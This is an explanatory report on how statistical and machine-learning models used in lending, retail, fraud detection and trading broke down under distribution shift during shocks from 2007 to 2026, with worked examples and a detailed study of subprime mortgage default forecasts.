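# How deployed machine learning systems failed during economic and social shocks

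## What can change between training a model and using it

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Lenders use these models to decide who gets a loan, online shops to decide what to recommend, trading firms to decide what to buy, and payment companies to decide which purchases to block. All of them rely on new cases behaving much like the old ones, which happens in most years but has failed to happen several times since 2007. When house prices fell, a pandemic closed shops, or interest rates rose faster than they had in decades, models that had passed their tests began to produce bad forecasts. Each of these episodes was a regime change, which is an abrupt and lasting change in the economic or social conditions that generate a model's data.

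### From past records to a decision

A car lender can fit a model to its records on earlier borrowers, including how much they owed, how long they had held credit and whether they repaid. Fitting the model means choosing the weight on each of those facts so that the forecasts come as close as possible to what the earlier borrowers did. The model then uses a new applicant's details to produce a score. In the United States, that score is based on an estimate of how likely the person is to fall more than 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years, according to *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score*, a 2010 Cleveland Fed commentary by Yuliya Demyanyk. Payment history makes up 35% of FICO, the best-known score, and the amount owed makes up another 30%. The lender then applies a decision rule to the score, usually a cut-off. People above it get the loan, and people below it pay more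 or go without. It can take up to two years for the lender to find out whether the forecast was accurate.

The same stages can take place in an afternoon for a bag of flour in one supermarket. A delivery service such as Instacart has records of when its shoppers looked for that flour and either scanned it or marked it as not found. Its model uses these records to estimate the probability that the flour is on the shelf, and the service must choose how high that probability has to be before it offers the flour to customers. If it requires a high probability, few people end up without something they ordered, but the online shop looks half empty. The service learns the outcome when a shopper reaches the shelf.

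### Two ways for the data to change

Write X for the facts that go into the model and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of facts and outcome, and it splits into two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes the mix of applicants, such as the share with a long credit history. P(Y|X) describes the outcomes for applicants with the same recorded facts, such as the share who default. A credit model estimates P(Y|X), but P(X) still matters because the mix of people in the training data determines whether the model learns about a given kind of applicant from thousands of examples or only a few.

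Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. It can happen slowly, as when a firm's customer base ages, which is close to the example in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015). In the pandemic it happened within days. Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* lists the ten most common Amazon searches for the week of 12 to 18 April 2020, when toilet paper, hand sanitizer, disinfectant wipes and several kinds of mask had displaced phone cases and Lego. According to the Benton Institute's extract of the article, the change took less than a week at the end of February and came first in Italy. More people were searching for "toilet paper" in April than in January, but they wanted the same thing when they did.

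Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now predicts a different outcome. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection to banks and insurers, had models that flagged surges in purchases of power tools or gardening supplies. In the spring of 2020, people stuck at home were buying those things. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports that Featurespace had to revise its models because the surges had become normal.

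Real shocks usually combine both kinds of change. Many people who searched for "face mask" before 2020 presumably wanted a cosmetic product, so both the frequency and the meaning of that search changed.

*Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, notes that researchers have never agreed on how to define these terms. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, so covariate shift counts as one type of it. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), about models of student learning, uses the term only when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. That definition would exclude most economic shocks, because P(X) nearly always changes too. Here, as in *Frouros*, "concept drift" means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

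### Ranking, calibration and the wait for outcomes

Rank ordering and calibration are two ways a model can be good. Rank ordering is its ability to put riskier cases above safer ones, whatever the absolute level of risk. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of a hundred applicants with a predicted 5% chance of default, about five should default, and of a hundred grocery items with a predicted 90% chance of being in stock, shoppers should find about ninety.

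An example with invented figures shows how the two differ. Suppose a lender's applicants have either long or short credit histories, and its model correctly forecasts, at the time of training, default rates of 2% for long histories and 10% for short ones.

| | Long history | Short history | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 80% of applicants, 2% default | 20% of applicants, 10% default | 3.6% default |
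| Covariate shift | 35%, 2% default | 65%, 10% default | 7.2% default |
| Concept drift, order kept | 80%, 4% default | 20%, 20% default | 7.2% default |
| Concept drift, order reversed | 80%, 8% default | 20%, 4% default | 7.2% default |

Defaults double in all three cases, so the lender can't tell from its total losses what changed. Under covariate shift, each forecast is still correct, but more of the applicants are risky, and the lender can reject some of them. When risk doubles for everyone, each forecast is half the true figure, so the model is no longer calibrated, but it still ranks applicants correctly because those with long histories remain safer. The case in the bottom row could occur if layoffs hit established borrowers while government relief went mainly to the rest, and the lender's cut-off would then reject the safer applicants.

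In the 2000s, US credit scores seem to have kept ranking borrowers in the right order while the risk at a given score rose. The Cleveland Fed commentary reports figures from VantageScore Solutions, a scoring company that the three US credit bureaus set up. A lender that accepted people with scores of 750 and up in 2003 could expect 0.8% of its loans to default. With the same cut-off in 2006 to 2008, it could expect 1.6%, and it would have had to raise the cut-off to 810 to get back to 0.8%. These are a vendor's numbers about its own product, but Demyanyk found the same pattern in a sample of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. In every year from 2005 to 2007, borrowers with higher scores fell behind less often, but the 2007 loans to people above 700 performed as badly as the 2005 loans to people between 500 and 600.

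The harm from a loss of calibration depends on the decision rule. A bank that always lends to the thousand best applicants needs only the ranking to choose them. A bank that sets each interest rate from the predicted chance of default will undercharge everyone if the predictions are too low. If the ranking still holds, the repair is fairly easy, since the bank can rescale the forecasts or move the cut-off. If it doesn't, the bank needs new data and perhaps new inputs.

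It would help, then, to know which kind of change lies behind a fall in performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to split the fall up. Their opening example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Let L(a, b) be the model's average error on a population with mix a when outcomes follow relation b, and let "shared" be a population made up of the kinds of people common in both states. Then

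L(new, new) − L(old, old) = (L(shared, old) − L(old, old)) + (L(shared, new) − L(shared, old)) + (L(new, new) − L(shared, new))

The middle bracket measures concept drift, because the people stay the same and the relation changes. The other two brackets measure covariate shift. The left one captures a larger share of people whom the model already found hard to classify, and the right one captures kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Reweighting the old data to resemble Maryland may deal with the hard cases, and surveying the missing groups may deal with the unfamiliar ones. If the relation itself has changed, the analyst probably needs new outcome data or additional inputs.

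Lenders commonly measure a scorecard's performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who repaid and borrowers who did not. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, points out that KS can fall even when nothing is wrong with the model, because a new cut-off or sales channel can change the mix of approved borrowers and narrow the gap. Wang proposes checking for sampling noise, then for a changed mix of business, then for covariate shift, and treating only the unexplained part of the drop as a sign that the model has deteriorated. The sequence is sensible, but Wang has tried it only on simulated data.

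Both methods need outcomes from the new conditions. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome is known. It is hours for the flour and two years for the car loan. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A firm can monitor the inputs while it waits for outcomes, so *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) recommends covariate shift as an early indicator of concept drift. But this indicator would miss the changes in the bottom two rows of the table, where the applicants look exactly as they did before and P(X) stays the same.

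Label delay also limits the training window, the stretch of past data used to fit a model. In March 2020, the newest loans with a complete two-year outcome dated from March 2018, so a lender that refitted its model on the day of the first lockdown would have used no data from the lockdown. Loans made in March 2020 did not have complete outcomes until March 2022, when the stimulus payments had ended and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. A longer window is more likely to contain a recession, but it also includes borrowers and products that no longer exist.

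The standard safeguard is an out-of-time test, in which developers fit a model on data from one period and test it on data from a later one. For example, they might fit it on loans from 2014 to 2016 and test it on loans from 2017. This is a better check than holding back a random part of the same years, because conditions can change between the two periods. But if both periods were calm, passing the test shows only that the model still works when one calm period follows another.

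### The shocks, 2007 to 2026

Between 2007 and 2009, US house prices fell, credit became scarce and unemployment rose to 10%. Households that had counted on refinancing their mortgages no longer could, and the same credit score now indicated more risk. Mortgages made in 2008 to people with a score of 700 were performing like mortgages made in 2006 to people with a score of 670, according to FICO figures cited in the Cleveland Fed commentary.

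In March 2020 lockdowns changed what people bought and how they earned, and governments then sent out money on a scale that no credit model had in its training data. Experian, one of the credit bureaus, cites research that US households spent about 40% of their first two stimulus payments, saved about 30% and put about 30% towards debt. Paying down debt improved credit scores for people whose jobs were no safer than before, which is a plausible source of concept drift in any model that uses the amount owed. Policy also altered the data used in epidemic forecasts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that interventions kept changing both how many people fell ill and how many got tested, and that the models that worked mostly predicted just five days ahead.

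From 2021 to 2023, inflation and then interest rates rose. US consumer prices were rising about 9% a year by mid-2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to above 5% in sixteen months. Budgets tightened as households spent their stimulus savings, and mortgage rates rose from around 3% to above 7%, which changed who could buy a house and at what price.

The market reversals began in April 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs and investors sold shares. Prices that had been moving in one direction turned abruptly. This is a problem for trend-following funds, whose models buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. Mannix (2025) reported in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget* that by December the funds were trying to fix this vulnerability.

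In 2026 the trouble centred on AI shares, which many funds held at once. Goldman Sachs data reported in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) show that stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8% on the same day three times that year, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, which had never happened between the pandemic and the end of 2025. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 index fell 4.4% on fears of tighter rules for data centres, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported that the index later traded more than 11% below its peak, then recovered about half of that by the end of the month. Conditions were still unsettled at the start of December, when traders put the chance of another rise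 in US interest rates that month at nearly 90%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

### Which models count, and why the record is patchy

Here, "machine learning" means any statistical model fitted to data and used to make live decisions. This includes credit scorecards, which add up points for a handful of facts, and factor models, which rank shares by a few measured traits such as how cheap they are or how fast they have lately risen, as well as neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Counting only neural networks would leave out most of the failures of 2007 to 2009, even though a scorecard is as exposed to a change in P(Y|X) as a neural network is. The type of model does matter for the repair, because an analyst can read a scorecard's weights and correct one by hand, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

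Outsiders have limited information about these failures. Scoring companies publish the main factors in their formulas but keep the exact formulas secret. Listed companies must tell investors about material losses but usually don't have to explain what the model got wrong, and private funds don't have to disclose anything to the public. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives October returns for ten managers but does not identify which trades came from a model and which from a person.

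Voluntary accounts are also biased, because they tend to come from firms that have already found a fix or that sell one. Instacart's engineers were already retraining their model by the time Fortune (2020) reported that a measure of its accuracy had dropped from 93% to 61%. The consultancy Pactera Edge said in 2020 that "automation is in tailspin", while other companies told the same reporter that they were getting by with an occasional manual correction. Supervisors are better placed to ask firms about their models, as the Bank of England did when it surveyed banks during the pandemic. Mortgages are the main exception to the secrecy. Researchers can obtain records of individual loans that include the credit score and repayment history, and can check whether the scores still ranked borrowers correctly without seeing the formula.

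## Why a sudden change causes errors, and why fast adaptation causes others

A model can fail after a shock because people change their behaviour, its inputs leave the range of the training data, its training window is too long or too short, or other firms act on similar forecasts. The usual response, retraining on recent data, helps with some of these problems and makes others worse.

### People respond to the rules, and to the model

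In the early 1970s economists used equations fitted to past data to work out what a new tax or a higher rate of inflation would do. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that such equations summarise people's decisions, and that people decide in the light of what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, so it also changes the fitted numbers. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The equations had the form

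y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, e is a random shock and θ stands for the fitted weights. Economists held θ fixed and tried out different values of x. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule the government follows when it sets x.

One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which works as a discount on new equipment. The best estimates of the time assumed that firms expected any credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to hurry, since the machine it buys at a discount today will be worth the full price (less wear) once the discount has gone. Let p be the chance that a credit in force continues next year, q the chance that an absent credit appears, r the cost of capital and δ the yearly wear on equipment. The extra investment when the credit comes on is then proportional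 to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

Lucas took r as 14% and δ as 15%. A credit that rarely comes but then stays (q = 0, p = 1) gives 0.29. A credit that is typically off for five years and on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, and one that comes often but never lasts gives about 7 times as much as the first. These ratios assume that firms finish adjusting within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to shrink them somewhat. Even so, an equation fitted when firms thought credits were permanent could be off by several times when they thought credits were temporary.

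A credit model may treat a missed payment as a sign of trouble. If the government then lets borrowers skip payments without penalty, many people who could pay will skip, and a missed payment will be a weaker sign of trouble. Lenders' incentives matter too. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) applies the Lucas critique to subprime lenders, who had less reason to look closely at borrowers once they could sell the loans.

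Lucas accepted that the big economic models forecast well a few quarters ahead. He attributed this to practices that textbooks left out. Forecasters refitted their equations often, ignored data from before 1947, and shifted an equation up or down by its average recent error. They were letting θ drift and following it, which works as long as θ moves slowly. A good short-term record is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do under a new rule, because θ can also change quickly. For example, Lucas expected an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge to change people's spending habits at once.

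In Lucas's argument, people respond predictably to a new rule only when they know about it and understand it. When policy follows no announced pattern, he thought their response would be impossible to forecast from past data. He also granted that some drift has other causes, such as new technology.

People can change their behavior in response to a model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the outcome it predicted. A prediction can make itself come true, as when a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and gets the click. It can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers fill it. Morgenstern thought this ruled out economic forecasting. In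 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still be correct after people respond to it. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. Let D(θ) be the data that appear once a firm uses a model with weights θ. The model's error in use is

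PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The weights appear twice because a firm's choice of model also influences the data the model will have to predict. When the firm retrains, it fits the next model to data that the last one helped produce.

Suppose a lender charges more to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. In this invented example, the actual default rate is 4% plus half the forecast. If the lender forecasts 4%, then 6% of borrowers default. It retrains the model and forecasts 6%, and 7% default. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 8%, where it matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point performatively stable. The lender would find no evidence against the model in its data, even though its own prices cause half the defaults.

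If raising the forecast by one point raised defaults by more than one point, retraining would keep pushing the forecast higher. In general, retraining settles when ε < γ/β, where ε is how much the data change when the model's weights change, γ is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. In the example, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 1, so the condition holds.

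That result assumes unlimited data at each round. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that a firm which retrains on the same limited number of cases each time never settles, even in a simple setting like the lender's. Each batch contains sampling error, and the feedback carries part of that error into the next batch. If s is the sampling error of one batch and μ the strength of the feedback (0.5 for the lender), the model keeps wandering around the stable point with a typical error of

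s / √(1 − μ²)

This is 15% more than s when μ is 0.5, and 2.3 times s when μ is 0.9. Kabra and Patel propose penalising each new model for departing from the last one and raising the penalty over time, which amounts to deliberately slow retraining. But their proof assumes that only the model changes the data. If a recession were also raising defaults, a lender that retrained slowly would fall behind the change.

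### Inputs outside the range of the training data

People may also behave as before while conditions go beyond anything in the records. The forecast then depends on the type of model. A decision tree sorts past cases into small groups of similar cases using yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation was above 3%. For a new case, it forecasts the average outcome of the group the case falls into. As *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains, a case beyond the data therefore gets a forecast close to the outcomes of the nearest training cases.

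Suppose a lender uses a decision tree to forecast the share of borrowers who will miss a payment (the figures are again invented). Its records cover years with inflation between 0% and 4%, and in the years above 3%, an average of 4.5% of borrowers missed a payment. When inflation reaches 9%, the tree puts the new cases in its "above 3%" group and still forecasts 4.5%. A linear model fitted to the same records might estimate the share as 1% plus the inflation rate, and so forecast 10%. The true figure could be 6% if wages keep up with prices, or 15% if they don't. The old records are consistent with either outcome, so both forecasts are guesses, though the linear model's at least responds to the change in inflation.

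A random forest, which averages the forecasts of many trees, has the same limit. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, give a short proof. A forest's forecast is a weighted average of the training outcomes Y₁ to Yₙ, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It follows that

smallest Y ≤ forecast ≤ largest Y

They saw the effect of this ceiling in forecasts of corn yields for Iowa counties. For the 2015 harvest, the random forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% larger than a linear regression's. Some seasons were hotter and drier than any in the training data, and better seed and technology kept raising yields, but a forest could never forecast a record crop. *Progression* (2024) tests four methods in simulations with inputs well beyond the training range, and an ordinary random forest did worst.

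Zhang and colleagues get round the ceiling by fitting a linear model first and then training a forest on its errors, so that the linear part can follow a trend. A firm can also train a forest to forecast the change in a quantity, since adding an ordinary rise to an already high level can produce a record forecast. These fixes bring back the linear model's weakness of continuing a trend with as much confidence far from the data as close to it. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes a tree whose uncertainty estimate grows with a case's distance from the training data. That seems more useful in a shock, because the firm could switch to a fallback when the uncertainty gets too large.

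*Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) tested how well several models forecast the US inflation of 2021 and 2022 three months ahead, using only the figures that had been published at each date. At the 2022 peak of 8.98%, repeating the latest figure gave a forecast of 8.56%, and a linear model based on current inflation gave 8.25%. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, gave 7.91%, and a random forest gave 7.29%. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Naghi and colleagues in which random forests also forecast US inflation poorly from 2020 to 2022.

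If trees can't extrapolate, one would expect this order, but a single month isn't enough to establish the cause. The elastic net, another linear model, gave 7.76%, lower than gradient boosting's figure, even though its predictions have no ceiling. Over the whole period, gradient boosting was the most accurate of the eight models at six and twelve months ahead, so a bank that had stopped using trees because of the peak would have lost accuracy in other months.

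### How much of the past to use

Even a model of the right type has to be fitted to some stretch of the past. In the following example all the figures are invented. A shop sells 100 bags of flour a day, give or take a random 20, and forecasts tomorrow's sales as the average of the last n days. Then a food scare raises the underlying level to 130. After k days at the new level, the average is too low by

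30 × (1 − k/n)

and the daily noise adds a random error of about 20/√n.

| | 28-day average | 10-day average |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 5 days after the jump | 24.6 too low | 15 too low |
| 10 days after the jump | 19.3 too low | no error apart from noise |
| Sales fall back to 100 on day 10 | 10.7 too high | 30 too high |

The shorter window is less accurate on ordinary days because it averages out less of the noise, but it catches up much sooner after the jump. If the scare ends on day 10, though, the 10-day average covers only scare days, and the shop orders 30 bags too many. The 28-day average is off by only about a third as much because it never fully adjusted.

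Which window does better over the whole episode depends on how long the scare lasts. If it lasts five days, the typical (root-mean-square) error over the 38 days after the jump, including noise, is 11.7 for the long window and 12.7 for the short one. If it lasts ten days, the short window is slightly better, at 14.9 against 15.8, and if sales never fall back, it is much better, at 11.5 against 15.7. On day 5 the shop has the same data in all three cases, so its sales data can't show which window to use. It would need outside information, such as when the factory will reopen.

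Label delay makes this harder. If outcomes arrive d days late, k − d replaces k in the formula. Until d days after the change, the average includes no data from the new conditions, no matter how short the window is.

Forecasts of US inflation went through such a reversal. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026), a model based only on past inflation did very well before 2020, missed the surge of 2021 and 2022, and then predicted persistently high inflation while inflation was falling. A model built on more detailed data also missed the surge but forecast a gradual decline. Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm, and Upstart, an online lender, have both described overcorrection in their own models.

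A firm can choose which years of data to use as well as how many. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) asks how someone could have forecast 2021 inflation with the data available in December 2020. Monthly US inflation averaged an annual rate of 6.93% in 2021, while forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%. A simple time-series model fitted to the full history gave a flat forecast of around 3.5%, because inflation had been low and stable for most of that history. The same model came far closer when fitted only to 1973–1980, the years of the oil shocks. When Stevanović kept the full-history model and corrected its forecast with the errors it had made in 1978 and 1979, the result was 6.83%.

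A shorter window of recent data would not have done this, because the recent years were calm. Methods that choose a window after detecting a break would not have helped either, because the break came after the forecast date. However, Stevanović chose the 1970s knowing how 2021 had turned out, which weakens the case for it. Stevanović responds that supply-chain pressure was already at a record and commodity prices were rising by December 2020, and that a version weighting past months by the similarity of their oil-price growth supports the result. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but a forecaster who relied on the 1970s in a year when prices stayed calm would have greatly overestimated inflation.

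### Many users of similar models

Crowding can make a firm lose money on a forecast that would have been right if fewer firms had acted on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes people driving home from a concert when an accident partly blocks the main road. The navigation system recommends a small country road, which is faster for the first few cars but jams when hundreds of drivers take it.

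The same can happen with shares. Suppose, again with invented figures, that several funds use similar models and each holds $100 million of the same share. Each fund sells a fifth of its original holding every time the price falls by another 5% of its starting level, and every $20 million of sales lowers the price by 1% of that level. Bad news then lowers the price by 5%. Four funds would sell $80 million in total, which lowers the price by another 4%, and the selling would stop with the price down 9%. Five funds would sell $100 million, which lowers the price by another 5% and triggers another round of sales. This would repeat until the funds had sold all their shares and the price was down 30%.

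The news and each model's earnings forecast are the same in both cases. Real funds don't all sell at the same threshold, so the change would be less abrupt, but the example shows why a fund can't work out its risk from its own positions alone. Replaying past prices wouldn't reveal the danger either if few funds held the share in those years. A fund also can't rely on the 1954 result, because it requires outcomes to vary continuously with forecasts, and a rule that sells at a fixed threshold can break that condition.

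Fast adaptation may make crowding worse. Funds that refit their models to the same few weeks of prices will probably end up with more similar models than funds that use different stretches of history, and they will change their positions at about the same time. There is little theory on how strong this effect is. Kabra and Patel noted in 2024 that settings with several interacting parties were still largely unstudied.

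Theory also can't show how large each effect was in a real episode, because different causes can produce the same error. A forecast that was too low in 2021 might reflect a tree model's inability to predict above the highest value in its training data, a training period made up mostly of calm years, or shoppers who had started to buy ahead of price rises. Analysts can separate the first two by fitting the same model to different years, as Stevanović did, or different models to the same years, as Agyekum and Obese did. A change in behaviour is harder to measure, because analysts must compare people who faced different incentives but had the same model inputs. To measure crowding, they would need to know what the other funds held, which funds rarely publish.

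## Credit models tested against loan records: subprime mortgages and a Chinese fintech lender

Researchers can measure a change in behaviour by fitting a model to older mortgages and testing whether the same recorded facts still predict the same risk in newer ones. Rajan and colleagues ran this test on American subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. Their model, fitted to loans made up to 2000, underestimated defaults in every later year and missed about three quarters of the defaults on the 2006 loans.

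### Why the same score came to mean more risk

Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006 through securitisation, which turns pools of loans into tradable securities. An investor can check hard information, meaning facts that a document can prove, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). A loan officer may also pick up soft information, which nobody outside the firm can verify, such as learning in an interview that the borrower is likely to lose their job or noticing that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Collecting soft information takes time, and a lender that sells the loan gets the same price with or without it.

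An example with invented figures shows how the share of loans sold affects the lender's choice. A hundred applicants have the same score and loan-to-value ratio. Ten of them would default if given loans, and each default would cost the owner of the loan $40,000. Interviews would identify the ten but cost $1,000 per applicant, or $100,000. The lender doesn't know in advance which loans it will sell. If it sells 35% of them, it can expect to bear $260,000 of the $400,000 in losses, so the interviews are worth paying for. If it sells 85%, its expected loss is only $60,000, so it skips them. The ten then get their loans, and the default rate among borrowers with identical records rises from zero to 10%. This is concept drift, and it can't be detected from the recorded inputs.

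Interest rates provide some evidence that lenders stopped using soft information. For each year, Rajan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in interest rates the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained (the R² of a regression). The share rose from 3% in 1997 to 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. In the early years, two borrowers with the same score and ratio could pay very different rates, presumably because loan officers knew other things about them. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, about three times as fast below a score of 600 as above it.

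Securitisation also made funding cheaper, but if lenders had simply responded by accepting riskier borrowers, they would have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates at a given credit score should have spread out. A more accurate credit score would have deserved more weight, which would explain the interest rates, but it should not have made default forecasts worse.

### The model's errors

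To test the forecasts, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a loan and converts the total into a probability of default. The facts were the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type, whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment, and how much documentation the borrower had supplied. They set the weights using about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000, then used the same weights to forecast how many of about 2.6 million later loans would default within two years. The forecasts below are the actual default rates minus the average errors they reported.

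| Year of loan | Forecast | Actual | Actual as a multiple of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.3 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.3 |

The predicted default rate was lower for 2006 loans than for 2001 loans, although the actual rate had doubled. This is probably partly because the average credit score of these borrowers rose from 611 to 636, which made them look safer. The data also somewhat understate the 2006 error, because they end in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

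If missing soft information caused the errors, they should be largest among borrowers with weak paper records, for whom soft information matters most. The errors followed this pattern. For 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller when the credit score was 70 points higher, and it grew with the loan-to-value ratio.

The comparison between full-documentation and low-documentation loans is stronger evidence. Borrowers with full documentation prove their income and assets, so an interview adds less. Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year on all earlier loans. In 2002 the average error was about 2.8 percentage points for both groups. By 2006 it was 20.1 points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 for full-documentation loans. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same postal areas, so local house prices and unemployment could explain the gap only if borrowers without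 documents were more sensitive to a downturn, which is plausible for people with irregular incomes.

The model's weight on the loan-to-value ratio may show how the drift worked. Among low-documentation loans from 1997 to 2000, a higher ratio went with slightly fewer defaults, other things equal. Borrowing more against a house doesn't make a borrower safer, but Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders had screened applicants with high ratios especially carefully, so those who got a loan were unusually reliable. The interest rate, which rises with the ratio, may also have absorbed some of the ratio's effect. Once lenders stopped screening, a model with that weight would have rated some of the riskiest loans as a little safer than average.

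Refitting every year reduced the average error from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans, but the errors were still too large. These figures overstate the benefit of retraining because they ignore label delay. The model for 2006 loans learned from the two-year outcomes of loans made throughout 2005, which became known only during 2007.

As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues repeated the exercise within the period of low securitisation. They forecast low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 using models fitted to the preceding years. The average errors were 0.91 and 0.97 points, neither distinguishable from zero, so the model could forecast a later year when lending practices stayed the same. But the test can't establish that securitisation caused the later errors, because other things also changed after 2000.

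All these figures come from the January 2009 working paper. In the 2015 journal article, Rajan and colleagues again conclude that a model fitted under low securitisation systematically underpredicts defaults under high securitisation. They add that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased, as would be expected if lenders had stopped using private knowledge to set the rate.

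### How much house prices explain

A rival explanation is that house prices fell. A borrower who loses their job while prices are rising can sell the house and repay the loan, but one who owes more than the house is worth can't. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, a working paper by Gerardi and colleagues, argues that analysts could have predicted how strongly foreclosures would respond to falling prices. Reports from the time suggest that analysts thought a fall was unlikely. On this account, they understood well enough how house prices affected default but underestimated the probability of a fall.

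Rating agencies graded mortgage-backed securities by simulating defaults, using default rates that came partly from 1990 to 2000, when house prices were rising and few borrowers defaulted. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009) points out that such models could not properly account for a general housing bust, in which many borrowers default at once.

Falling house prices do not appear to explain all of the error. Average US house prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so for loans made in 2004 or before, national prices were no lower two years later. The fixed model still underpredicted defaults on those loans by 4 to 8 percentage points. For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan was made, which no forecaster could have known. In the version refitted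 every year, this reduced the error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, leaving 59% and 40% of the original errors.

The remaining error may still include some effect of house prices. State averages hide much steeper price falls in some towns. The model also learned the effect of price changes mostly from years when prices rose, so it had to extrapolate when they fell.

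The two accounts fit together because a default forecast depends both on what might happen to house prices and on how borrowers would fare in each case:

P(default) = P(prices rise) × P(default if they rise) + P(prices fall) × P(default if they fall)

Suppose, using invented figures, that loans with the same recorded facts default 5% of the time when house prices rise and 20% when they fall. Forecasters who put the chance of a fall at 5% would predict a default rate of 5.75%. Then lenders stop interviewing applicants, and the two default rates rise to 8% and 30%. The forecast is now about 2 points too low while prices rise, which worries few people, and 24 points too low when they fall. Knowing about the fall in advance would have removed most of that error by raising the forecast to 20%, but the forecast would still have been 10 points too low. The loan records show a similar pattern, with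 moderate errors before 2005 and very large ones afterwards, and knowing future prices removes around half of the later errors.

Each part of the mistake needs a different fix. A lender can prepare for an unlikely fall in house prices by estimating its losses if one happened. But the estimate would still be wrong if it used default rates from a time when lenders screened borrowers more carefully.

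Direct comparisons of sold and unsold loans give mixed support to the claim about screening. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that privately securitised loans did worse than unsecuritised loans that looked the same on paper. The effect was strongest among prime mortgages, which go to borrowers with good credit. Securitised prime loans with adjustable rates became delinquent at a 30% higher rate. Among subprime loans, however, the securitised ones did better in the baseline estimates. This counts against Rajan and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it, because a lender that can't tell which loans it will sell has a reason to skip the interviews for all of them, and the loans it keeps will be just as bad.

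### The same failure without securitisation

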